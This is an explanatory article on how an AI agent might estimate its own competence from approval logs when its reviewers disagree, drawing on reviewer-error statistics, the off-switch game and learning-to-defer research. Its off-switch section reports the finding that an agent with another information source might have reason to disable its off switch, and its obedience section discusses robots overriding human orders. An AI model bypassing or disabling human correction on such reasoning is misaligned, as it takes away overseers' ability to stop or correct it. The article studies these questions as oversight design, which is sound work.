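# What an AI agent should learn about its own competence when its reviewers disagree

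## The problem: one agent, several reviewers, conflicting verdicts

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and placing orders. Some of these actions do irreversible harm, so many agents wait for permission before acting. A reviewer is the person or model that approves or refuses an action, or takes control once it is under way. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses both kinds of reviewer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the user answers most requests in manual mode, while a second model reviews actions in auto mode.

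Over time the verdicts form an approval record of what the agent proposed, who reviewed it, and what they decided. Developers would like to use this record to relax supervision, because an agent that has to wait for approval can't work through the night, and people get tired of approving requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so developers may reasonably wonder why the agent still asks.

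Experts also advise relaxing supervision when an agent has a good record. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, the work of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The companion report recommends that developers use data on an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". This is sensible advice, but it depends heavily on what counts as demonstrated performance. Approval depends on the reviewer as well as the action, and most organisations have more than one reviewer.

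Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give a formula for earned autonomy. They divide an agent's outputs for one skill into equal windows and compute the share of outputs in each window that a human had to correct. To move up a level, the agent must have a correction rate that is lower than it was three windows earlier and below a fixed ceiling. If a validated quality scorer exists, enough outputs must also pass it. A human must authorise the promotion, but demotion is automatic when the correction rate climbs too high. Weber and Taneja admit that a low correction rate can mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

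An agent can also use the record to predict its reviewer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) explores whether a user's past permission decisions, and those of other users, can predict what the user will decide next. An agent with a good predictor could skip many questions. But it would have learned what its reviewer approves, which includes many bad actions if the reviewer is careless.

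### Levels of autonomy and the signals they produce

The level of autonomy is how much human involvement an action requires. A common scheme has four levels, each producing its own kind of feedback. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues developed the version below for delivery robots and self-driving cars in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020).

| Level of autonomy | What the reviewer does | Signals the agent can receive |
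|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| Verified | Answers before the agent acts | Approve or refuse |
| Supervised | Watches and can take control | Override or silence |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | None |

An override is a reviewer taking control from an agent that is already acting. Silence is harder to interpret, because a supervising reviewer who doesn't intervene may have watched and been content, or may have been looking at something else. When a reviewer refuses an action, it never happens, so nobody finds out whether it would have gone well. Outcomes are therefore visible only for approved actions, which statisticians call the problem of selective labels. At the unsupervised level, reviewers send no signals, so an agent that gets there by mistake won't learn of the mistake from them.

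*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. It treats the level as a design decision that can be made separately from the agent's capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a small, simple job.

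### Competence of the agent, competence of the arrangement

"Competence" can refer to two quantities. Task competence is the probability that the agent's action in a given situation is actually good. Operating competence is the best level of autonomy for the agent in that situation, given the reviewers it has.

Basich and colleagues formalise operating competence as the level with the lowest expected cost, given exact knowledge of how the human would respond. They stress that it describes the human and the agent together rather than the agent's own abilities. A reviewer who misunderstands what the agent can do may therefore lower its operating competence, even if the agent performs well. Replacing the reviewer may change the agent's operating competence without changing its task competence.

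Companies have begun to make a similar distinction for practical reasons. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil rates an agent twice, once for what it can do and once for what it may do. The capability rating sets an upper bound. The company then lowers the permitted level until the risk is acceptable, considering among other things whether people can reverse the agent's actions. The paper compares this to ordinary employment, where someone may be fully able to do a job and still need a signature first. The permitted level isn't quite the same as operating competence, because it records what an organisation has decided to allow, which may not be the best choice. But on either idea, an agent cannot infer its ability from how much freedom it has.

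### Leniency and discernment

Reviewers, too, differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. Leniency, the opposite of severity, is a reviewer's general readiness to approve. Discernment is how well a reviewer's verdicts separate good actions from bad ones, however lenient the reviewer is.

The standard tool for telling them apart is signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception that Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people who oversee AI. It needs two numbers per reviewer. The hit rate H is the share of good actions that the reviewer approves. The false-alarm rate F is the share of bad actions that the reviewer approves. Discernment is then

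d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Leniency depends on the sum of the same two terms: the higher z(H) + z(F), the readier the reviewer is to approve.

*The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* gives a small worked example in which people judge whether sentences are acceptable. They accept 20 of 25 good sentences and 10 of 25 bad ones, so the hit rate H is 0.8 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.4. The corresponding z values are 0.842 and −0.253, and their difference, d′, is about 1.1. A judge who accepted good and bad sentences at the same rate would have a d′ of zero.

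A single accuracy score hides this distinction. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement with an AI don't reveal how much evidence a human decision-maker demands before deciding. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in AI reviewers in *Beyond Accuracy*. They had five language models judge restaurant recommendations that were either correct or contained one planted error, and varied how detailed an account of the checking came with each recommendation. The reviewers caught at least 99% of the errors throughout. But as the account grew longer, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. In two of the five models, the share barely changed. An agent reviewed by the most susceptible model would get far fewer approvals after explaining itself at greater length, even though its recommendations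 were no worse.

### Three reviewers and one agent: an illustration

In this invented example, 80% of an agent's proposed actions are good, and three reviewers each see a random sample of them.

| Reviewer | Approves good actions | Approves bad actions | Overall approval rate | Good actions among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 5% | 61% | 98% |
| B | 98% | 80% | 94.4% | 83% |
| C | 97% | 97% | 97% | 80% |

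A's approval rate, for instance, is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.61. A is strict but good at telling good actions from bad ones (d′ of about 2.3). B is lenient and notices some bad actions (d′ of about 1.2). C approves 97% of good and bad actions alike, so its d′ is zero, and its approval leaves the probability that an action was good at 80%. A's approval rate is far below the agent's task competence, and the other two are far above it.

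Most dashboards would pool the verdicts, treating them as if they came from a single reviewer, and show one approval rate instead of three. If A, B and C handle 20%, 40% and 40% of the requests, the pooled rate is 89%. If A then moves to another team and keeps only 5% of the requests, while B takes 45% and C takes 50%, the pooled rate rises to 94%, even though neither the agent nor any of the reviewers has changed.

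Weber and Taneja designed their promotion rule around one directing professional. If the rule were applied to these pooled numbers, with each refusal counted as a correction, the correction rate would fall from 11% to 6%. With a ceiling of 10%, the agent would pass both correction tests. Only the quality scorer, if there is one, or the human who signs off could still prevent the promotion. Checking for fatigue would not help, since no reviewer has become less attentive. The seeded checks that Weber and Taneja recommend would do better, provided the planted cases include bad actions and someone tallies the results by reviewer, because C would approve nearly all of the bad actions.

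With the same numbers, the two kinds of competence can differ widely. Suppose a good action earns 1 point, a bad one loses 5, asking loses 0.1, and having a human do the whole job earns 0.1 after subtracting the value of the human's time. This example leaves out supervised autonomy. Acting alone yields 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. Asking A first yields 0.45, because A stops almost every bad action. Asking B yields about −0.12, and asking C about −0.29. So the agent should ask for approval when A is available and leave the job to a human when only B or C is, even though it is right 80% of the time in every case.

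### What a conflict between reviewers can mean

So far A and B have reviewed separate actions. If they review the same one and their errors are independent, they will disagree about 36% of the time, nearly always because A refuses something that B approves. When that happens, the action is good in 56% of cases. That is a reason to doubt the action more than usual, but the agent can only do this calculation if it already knows how A and B behave. Usually it doesn't, and then it has to work out which of four kinds of disagreement this is: a slip, or a difference in severity, knowledge or values.

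A slip is a random error. The reviewer misreads the request or hits the wrong key, and would probably decide differently on a second look. Basich and colleagues allow for this by assuming a small probability that a human who sees the same request twice will answer differently. Slips are harmless because more data averages them out. The other three are systematic disagreements, which recur and which one can predict from who is reviewing. Averaging doesn't remove them, and the average shifts whenever the mix of reviewers does.

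Severity is the most familiar of these. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, who labelled the same 125 actions of a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among all three was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Because the reviewers were personas and Turan deliberately chose hard cases, the figures are weak evidence of how often human reviewers disagree. They do show how much the line between safe and unsafe can depend on the reviewer. Two reviewers who differ only in severity rank the actions in the same order but draw the line at different points, so the more lenient one approves everything the stricter one approves.

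When reviewers disagree because they know different things, their verdicts can look random until someone finds the missing fact. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that asks permission to open closed doors and gets approval half the time. The robot sees no pattern until it starts to record the size of the door and finds that the human approves every light door and refuses every heavy one. In this example a single reviewer knows more than the robot does. The same thing can happen with several reviewers when only one of them knows the door is heavy. That reviewer's refusal then deserves more weight than all the approvals, and the agent should not discard it as noise or as one person's severity.

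Reviewers who know the same facts can also disagree because they want different things. If an agent proposes to delete old customer records, a reviewer who cares most about privacy may approve, while one who wants the data for later analysis refuses. If the agent proposes to copy the records to a second server instead, their verdicts may reverse. A difference in severity can't explain this, because neither reviewer is stricter overall. Such disagreements also complicate the definition of task competence, which assumes that an action is in fact good or bad. If reviewers disagree about what "good" means, the agent has a separate task competence by each reviewer's standard, and there may be no single figure they would all accept.

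All four cases look the same in the log, with one approval and one refusal. But a slip should hardly change the agent's view of itself, while a refusal from a reviewer who knows more should change it a good deal, at least for that kind of action. Statistical models, simulations, studies of human judges and the logs of deployed agents are all relevant to telling these cases apart and to working out what the agent may conclude about itself when its reviewers disagree.

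## Statistical models of reviewer error, and what approvals alone cannot reveal

If an agent knows how its reviewers behave, it can use Bayes' rule to work out what each verdict implies. Otherwise, it has to estimate both the reviewers' behavior and its own task competence from the same record. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem since at least 1979, because doctors often disagree about a patient when there is no definitive test.

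### How much a verdict is worth

In the invented example, 80% of the agent's actions are good, so the odds that any one of them is good are 4 to 1. When a reviewer gives a verdict, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the rate at which the reviewer gives that verdict to good actions, divided by the rate for bad ones. Reviewer A approves 75% of good actions and 5% of bad ones, so A's approval multiplies the odds by 15, raising them to 60 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

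| Verdict | Multiplies the odds by | Probability that the action is good |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 80% |
| A approves | 15 | 98% |
| B approves | 1.2 | 83% |
| A refuses | 0.26 | 51% |
| B refuses | 0.10 | 29% |
| A refuses, B approves | 0.32 | 56% |
| A approves, B refuses | 1.5 | 86% |
| C approves or refuses | 1 | 80% |

A refusal from B is stronger evidence that an action is bad than a refusal from A, even though A has much better discernment, because A refuses a quarter of all good actions and B refuses almost none. For the same reason, when one reviewer approves and the other refuses, the action is probably fine if A approved it, but the odds are close to even if B did.

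Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) put this in a convenient form in *Learning From Crowds*. If reviewers err independently, the log odds that an action is good are a weighted sum of their verdicts, and each reviewer's weight is

logit(H) + logit(1 − F),

where H and F are the hit rate and false-alarm rate from before, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The weight is 4.0 for A, 2.5 for B and zero for C. C's leniency raises the first term and lowers the second by exactly as much.

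### Estimating reviewers without an answer key

To use these weights, somebody has to know H and F. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them when nobody knows the right answers. Their model, applied to an agent, has three parts. Every action has a hidden true label, and a share p of the actions is good. Every reviewer has an error table, often called a confusion matrix, with the probability of each verdict for each true label. With only two labels and two verdicts, the table comes down to H and F. Finally, once the true label is fixed, one reviewer's mistakes tell you nothing about another's. The probability that A refuses an action and B approves it is then

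p(1 − H_A)H_B + (1 − p)(1 − F_A)F_B.

If the true labels were known, anyone could find the error rates by counting. If the error rates were known, Bayes' rule would give the probable labels. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, goes back and forth between the two:

1. For each action, take the share of its reviewers who approved it as a first guess at the probability μ that it is good.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional counts. An action with μ = 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a good action and 0.3 of a bad one. Estimate H for each reviewer as the share of the good total that the reviewer approved, F as the share of the bad total, and p as the average μ.
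3. Recalculate each μ by Bayes' rule, using the new H, F and p.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop moving.

Dawid and Skene called EM "slow but sure". No round of EM makes the observed verdicts less probable under the model, but it can settle on a solution that is only the best among those nearby, so Raykar and colleagues suggest running it from several starting points.

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give the example of three radiologists who read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who had worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. If the majority vote is treated as correct, 76 men had the condition, and the first radiologist missed 11 of them, or 14%. Under the fitted model, the first radiologist's estimated miss rate is 24%, and an estimated 5.4% of the men had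 the condition, compared with 4.5% by majority vote.

The estimates differ because a majority vote counts every man with a single positive reading as healthy. Under Walter and Irwig's estimates, such a man has about a 27% chance of having the condition if only the first radiologist flagged him, but a 6% chance if only the second did, because the second raises about three times as many false alarms.

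Researchers now apply the same method to AI models. *BayesPath* (2026) describes an agent that examines microscope slides of tissue, and treats the agent's own image-reading model as the fallible observer. EM recovered the model's main misreadings without any correct labels, including its tendency to misidentify heart tissue as muscle. The agent looks at each slide several times, and the formula scales these votes so that together they count as one. This is sensible because repeated readings by one model are not equivalent to readings by separate observers.

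### Features, difficulty and expertise

Dawid and Skene's model estimates the quality of actions that reviewers have already seen, but an agent also needs to predict the quality of its next action. Raykar and colleagues make this possible by replacing the single p with a classifier that predicts from an action's features how likely it is to be good. They train the classifier and estimate the reviewers' error rates in the same EM loop.

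They tested this on 2,115 regions of mammograms that biopsies had shown to be malignant or benign, using simulated labels from two expert radiologists and three novices. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. This probability was 0.913 for their classifier, 0.882 when they trained it on majority votes, and 0.915 when they trained it on the biopsy results. With one expert and seven novices, it was 0.967 for the estimated labels and 0.872 for majority voting.

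But the simulated radiologists made errors in exactly the way the model assumes. With four real radiologists and 75 lesions, the estimated labels scored barely higher than majority voting, at 0.944 against 0.937. The classifier gained more, at 0.879 against 0.828, although 75 lesions is a small sample.

Some actions are harder to judge than others, and Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues added this in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009). In their model the log odds that a labeller is right equal the labeller's skill multiplied by how easy the item is. They simulated images that were half easy and half hard. Everyone got the easy ones right, while good labellers were right on 95% of the hard ones and bad labellers on 54%. Their method mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid and Skene's 8.4%, and majority voting 11.2%. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but the error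 rates only make sense if it was the other way round.)

This model would suit an approval record badly because it has one skill number per reviewer and no term for leniency. In the running example, A's verdict is correct 79% of the time, B's 82% and C's 78%, so accuracy alone barely separates them. Most actions are good, so a reviewer who approves nearly everything is usually right. A model for approvals needs both H and F. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, keep both and add item effects, including difficulty, to Dawid and Skene's model.

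*Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2010) lets a reviewer's reliability depend on the item, which fits the case where only one reviewer knows that the door is heavy. However, *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that for several models with item difficulty and annotator ability, it is unclear whether any amount of data would determine the parameters.

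### Severity and the missing zero

Examiners who mark essays have the same trouble as reviewers, and testing specialists usually handle it with the many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Linacre introduced in 1989. It places the quality of the work and the severity of the examiner on one scale. For a plain approve-or-refuse decision it reduces to

logit P(approve) = quality − severity.

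If an action has quality 2, a reviewer with severity −1 approves it with probability 95%, and one with severity 2 approves it half the time. Adding 10 to the quality of every action and the severity of every reviewer leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted approvals don't change either. So no number of verdicts can distinguish an excellent agent with harsh reviewers from a poor agent with lenient ones.

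Analysts often work around this by setting the average severity to zero. The model can then be estimated, but "quality" means quality by the standards of the current reviewers, and those standards shift when a strict reviewer leaves. Judging whether the actions are good in any other sense requires outside information, such as some actions of known quality or a reviewer of known severity.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness, using a questionnaire that 11,143 people had already answered. The Rasch model, fitted to the language models' ratings alone, ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But this couldn't show whether the language models were stricter than people, since each scale has its own zero. When Sachdeva and Boudol anchored the scale by fixing the comments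 and questions at their human values, they found that all nine language models rated comments as hateful more readily than the median human did. Similarly, an agent with no anchor can learn which of its actions are better than others, but not how many are good enough.

Their results also cast doubt on treating severity as one fixed number. It varied with the question in 30 of the 90 model-question combinations. Reversing the question order made GPT-OSS 120B roughly half as likely to move up to the more hateful answer. Human severity can also drift over time, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which advises monitoring it.

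Another weakness of the basic Rasch model is that it assumes all reviewers respond equally sharply to quality. C refuses rarely and at random, but the model would treat C as an extremely lenient reviewer and each refusal as a sign that the action was terrible. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) reviews and extends generalised versions that let reviewers differ in consistency as well as severity. These versions need more data, and they still need an anchor.

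### Why it takes three reviewers

Dawid and Skene's model avoids the problem of an undefined zero point because it treats "good" and "bad" as two separate classes instead of points on a line, but it needs several verdicts on the same action. Walter and Irwig show why by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies in the data. With R reviewers, there are 2R + 1 unknowns (two error rates for each reviewer, plus the share of good actions), and the possible combinations of verdicts supply 2^R − 1 independent frequencies.

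| Reviewers per action | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Approvals from two reviewers leave much undetermined. Suppose A and B review thousands of the same actions. Both approve 59.6% of them, only B approves 34.8%, only A approves 1.4%, and neither approves 4.2%. Each column below reproduces these figures, apart from rounding.

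| | If A never errs | As in the example | If B never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's task competence | 61% | 80% | 94% |
| A approves good / bad actions | 100% / 0% | 75% / 5% | 63% / 25% |
| B approves good / bad actions | 98% / 89% | 98% / 80% | 100% / 0% |

Reviewing more actions wouldn't help, because the three accounts always predict the same verdicts. The agent would conclude that it is either unreliable or very good, depending on which reviewer it believes.

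A third reviewer can break the tie. How strongly two reviewers' verdicts go together, measured by their covariance, is

p(1 − p)(H₁ − F₁)(H₂ − F₂).

With three reviewers A, B and C, you can multiply the covariances of the two pairs that include A and divide by the covariance of the third pair. The terms for B and C cancel, leaving p(1 − p)(H_A − F_A)². The same calculation works for B and C, and how often all three approve the same action then determines p.

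C can't be that third reviewer, because C's verdicts are unrelated to anyone else's. Two of the three covariances are therefore zero, and the calculation can't be done. A developer could find out that C is uninformative, but would still not know whether to believe A or B.

*Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables* (2014) gives the general result, a special case of a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. Three conditionally independent observations identify the hidden class for all but exceptional parameter values, up to swapping the labels. The swap means that there is always a mirror-image solution in which the agent is good 20% of the time and every reviewer has things backwards. For approvals with two labels, the model is identifiable when:

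- at least three reviewers judge the same actions, and their errors are independent given the true label;
- each of the three approves good and bad actions at different rates;
- the sample contains both good and bad actions;
- each reviewer's error rates stay the same across the sample;
- the reviewers are, on the whole, better than chance, which rules out the mirror image.

Not every reviewer has to see every action, because EM can skip missing verdicts. Walter and Irwig explain that two reviewers, rather than three, are enough if they judge two groups of cases, the condition is more common in one group than in the other, and each reviewer's error rates are the same in both groups. Two are also enough if one reviewer's error rates are known. Treating the senior reviewer as infallible is risky, because the senior's mistakes then count against the junior.

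Asking one reviewer three times exposes random slips but not consistent errors, because a reviewer who always approves a certain kind of bad action will approve it all three times.

Even the full set of conditions assumes that each action has one true label, so a reviewer who wants something different from the others will show up in the error table as making mistakes.

### What a log with one verdict per action contains

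Most approval logs fall far short of these conditions, because one person answers each request and the agent moves on. Each reviewer then contributes only an approval rate, equal to pH + (1 − p)F. C's rate of 97% fits a reviewer who ignores the action and an agent that is right 80% of the time equally as well as a perfect reviewer and an agent that is right 97% of the time.

If requests go to reviewers at random, the approval rates are comparable because everyone sees the same mix of actions. The gap between A's 61% and C's 97% must then come from the reviewers. If they both saw the same actions, they would disagree on at least 36% of them, so their error rates must add up to at least 36%. We can't tell from the log how to divide those errors between them. We could learn much more if it also recorded how things turned out, as studies of courts and hospitals do. Without random assignment,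 even the comparison of approval rates fails, because A may be getting the dangerous requests.

A log that also records the kind of action contains a little more information. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time on routine edits and 60% on database changes, and makes two routine edits for every database change.

| Reviewer | Approves routine edits | Approves database changes |
|---|---|---|
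| A | 68% | 47% |
| B | 96% | 91% |
| C | 97% | 97% |

If each reviewer's H and F are the same for both kinds of work, the drop from one column to the other is proportional to H − F. A's verdicts are then about four times as sensitive to quality as B's, and C's aren't sensitive at all. A developer could see this even if no two people had reviewed the same action. Raykar and colleagues' classifier uses the same sort of information when it learns from features.

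I would call this a useful warning sign rather than a measurement, because it assumes that error rates don't change with the kind of work. Reviewer A may dislike all database changes, even good ones. Raykar and colleagues admit that the assumption isn't entirely true even of radiologists, some of whom are better at spotting certain kinds of lesion.

### Shared blind spots

Three reviewers on every action still won't help if they make the same mistakes. Suppose a company adds a copy of B, perhaps the same model under a different name, that approves and refuses exactly what B does. Dawid and Skene's model assumes independent errors, so two reviewers can agree every time only if both follow the hidden label perfectly. EM's best fit is therefore the "B never errs" column above. This fit rates A, the best reviewer of the three, as the only one who makes mistakes. It puts the agent's task competence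 at 94% when the truth is 80%, and it treats any action that B and the copy approve as certainly good when the real probability is 83%.

The data would not reveal the problem, because three reviewers give seven frequencies for seven unknowns, which leaves none for testing the fit. Walter and Irwig warn that when errors are positively correlated, the estimated error rates come out too low, and an observer may look unskilled only because the others err together. This may have happened in their own X-ray data. The second radiologist looks the worst of the three, but they note that the figures also fit correlated errors between the first and the third. A fourth reviewer makes a test possible, though it may have little power to detect the problem.

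AI reviewers share many errors, though they are rarely exact copies of one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.98% expected from independent judges of the same quality.

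Kohli converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an effective number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on these questions, slightly below the 72.0% from majority vote. Adding a term for question difficulty probably wouldn't fix the method, since shared difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall from independent voting in Kohli's main analysis.

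Strong models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three amount to 1.4 independent judges. Using models from three different companies made little difference. Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more, because the errors of the frontier models and those of smaller open models were almost uncorrelated. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models.

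Some dependence is tolerable if we know which observations it affects. *Dependent Latent Class Models* (2022) shows that a model can remain identifiable when some observations depend on each other, provided the observations can be sorted into three suitable groups that are independent of one another. B and the copy would form one group, so the company would still have to find two more.

The more direct remedy is a set of cases with trusted answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two model classifiers, too few for Dawid and Skene's method alone, and set the starting values for EM with 400 human-labelled examples.

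The seeded checks that Weber and Taneja recommend could supply the trusted cases for an agent. If a company slips 20 known bad actions into the queue, A should approve about one of them, B about 16 and C about 19. The copy of B would approve the same 16 as B, so the test would expose both. Such a test finds only the blind spots its designers thought to include, so it would miss any that they share with the reviewers.

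## Theory of when to act, when to defer and whom to ask

An agent that knows its reviewers' error rates still has to decide when to ask and whom. One line of theory explains why an agent that tries to be useful would accept correction. Another, called learning to defer, covers how to train a system to hand over the cases that someone else would handle better.

### Why an uncertain agent would wait for permission

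*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human, U, may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Acting at once includes bypassing the human in any way, such as by disabling the off switch.

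The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and E is an average over the robot's beliefs about U. The first term is the expected value of waiting. The second is the value of acting at once or of switching off, whichever is better.

If the human allows every good action and stops every bad one, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is almost sure that the action is good. The human's decision provides information about whether U is positive without reducing utility, and such information can't make the robot's choice worse on average.

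Real reviewers fall short of this. In the running example, a good action earns 1 point and a bad one loses 5. The table shows the expected points per action, before any deduction for asking, for the original agent and for two agents that are more competent.

| Chance that the action is good | Act alone | Ask A | Ask B | Ask C | Ask a perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.20 | 0.55 | −0.02 | −0.19 | 0.80 |
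| 95% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

When the agent is right 80% of the time, A is the only one of the three worth asking, since doing nothing earns zero. At 95%, B is the best choice even though A has much better discernment, because bad actions are rare and A still refuses a quarter of the good ones. At 99%, the agent does best by acting without asking any of them. So an agent that is right 80% of the time but believes it is right 99% of the time would stop asking A and lose 0.75 points per action as a result.

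Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general pattern for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(correction).

Here π′(U) is how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value U rises, which is a form of discernment. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. If the human's decisions don't depend on U, the first term is zero and corrections only lose value. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

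Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance. A robot that is too sure of what the human wants, and knows the human to be irrational, has less reason to accept the off switch, while one that is too unsure asks so often that it is little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Excess uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

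The game has a single human, who makes one decision and is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the robot had another source, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. An approval record is arguably such a source, since an agent that can predict the verdict gains less by waiting for it.

### Obedience to a human who makes mistakes

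*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives a robot a series of orders. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows how much each feature of it matters. The paper compares a robot that obeys every order with one that estimates the human's preferences from the orders so far and does whatever is best by that estimate, even if the human ordered something else. The autonomy advantage is the extra value that the second robot earns, on average, over the obedient one.

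If the second robot has a correct model and makes the best use of it, its advantage is never negative. Blind obedience is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. A single order may be a mistake, while the robot's estimate draws on every order so far. After enough orders, the robot follows only those that are best. When the human makes more mistakes, the robot's advantage is larger in the long run but takes longer to appear, because the orders are poorer evidence.

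Milli and colleagues make a strong argument for giving agents discretion. They point out that a self-driving car should defer to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual. Since no human is perfectly rational, a strictly obedient agent always performs worse than it could.

The simulations in the second half of *Should Robots be Obedient?* gave the robot ten possible actions. When its model left out some of the features that the human cared about, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have. Its advantage could then turn negative, meaning that blind obedience would have been better. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still reached the full advantage in the end.

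The robot that ignores the size of doors has this problem. It would treat a refusal to open a heavy door as a slip, and it gets its advantage by discounting slips. Several reviewers could make this worse. If two people with opposite preferences take turns giving orders, no single set of preferences fits both, so they would look to the robot like one very erratic human, the kind it gains most by disobeying, according to the theory.

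Milli and colleagues propose that the robot obey its first few orders while checking whether it would have followed each one had it come first. With a suitable estimation method, a robot follows any first order that some set of preferences could justify. So if it would often have refused, its model probably can't express what the human wants, and it should stay obedient. With ten trial orders, a robot using this check did better than one without it when features were missing from its model, and equally well when none were.

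They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should err on the side of obedience for now. Both readings are consistent with the mathematics, and the choice between them depends on how complete one thinks the agent's model is. For an agent that learns from approvals, the cautious reading seems better because a plain log of approvals and refusals omits the reasons behind them.

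### Acting alone or asking an expert

Research on learning to defer begins with cases whose correct answers are known. A system either answers a case itself or passes it to an expert, who may be a person or another model. If a wrong answer costs 1 no matter who gives it, the system should act alone when

P(own answer is right) ≥ P(best expert is right) − cost of asking.

The best expert is the one with the highest value on the right-hand side, so a cheap expert can beat a more accurate one.

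Take the earlier agent that makes two routine edits for every database change, and suppose it can ask a developer or a database administrator. These are their chances of being right:

| | Routine edits | Database changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 90% | 60% |
| Developer | 95% | 75% |
| Database administrator | 80% | 97% |

Suppose asking a reviewer counts as a 10-point drop in accuracy. After that deduction, the developer scores 85% on routine edits, so the agent should make those alone. The administrator scores 87% on database changes, so the agent should ask about those. This policy scores 89% overall. An agent that knew only the averages would do much worse. It would compare its own 80% with adjusted scores of 78% for the developer and 76% for the administrator, and never ask anyone.

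The rule also depends on who is free. When the administrator is away, the agent should take database changes to the developer, since asking the developer is worth 65%. If both are so busy that asking carries a 40-point penalty, the agent should make the changes alone, even though it is wrong 40% of the time. Reviewers' availability changes the agent's operating competence without changing its task competence.

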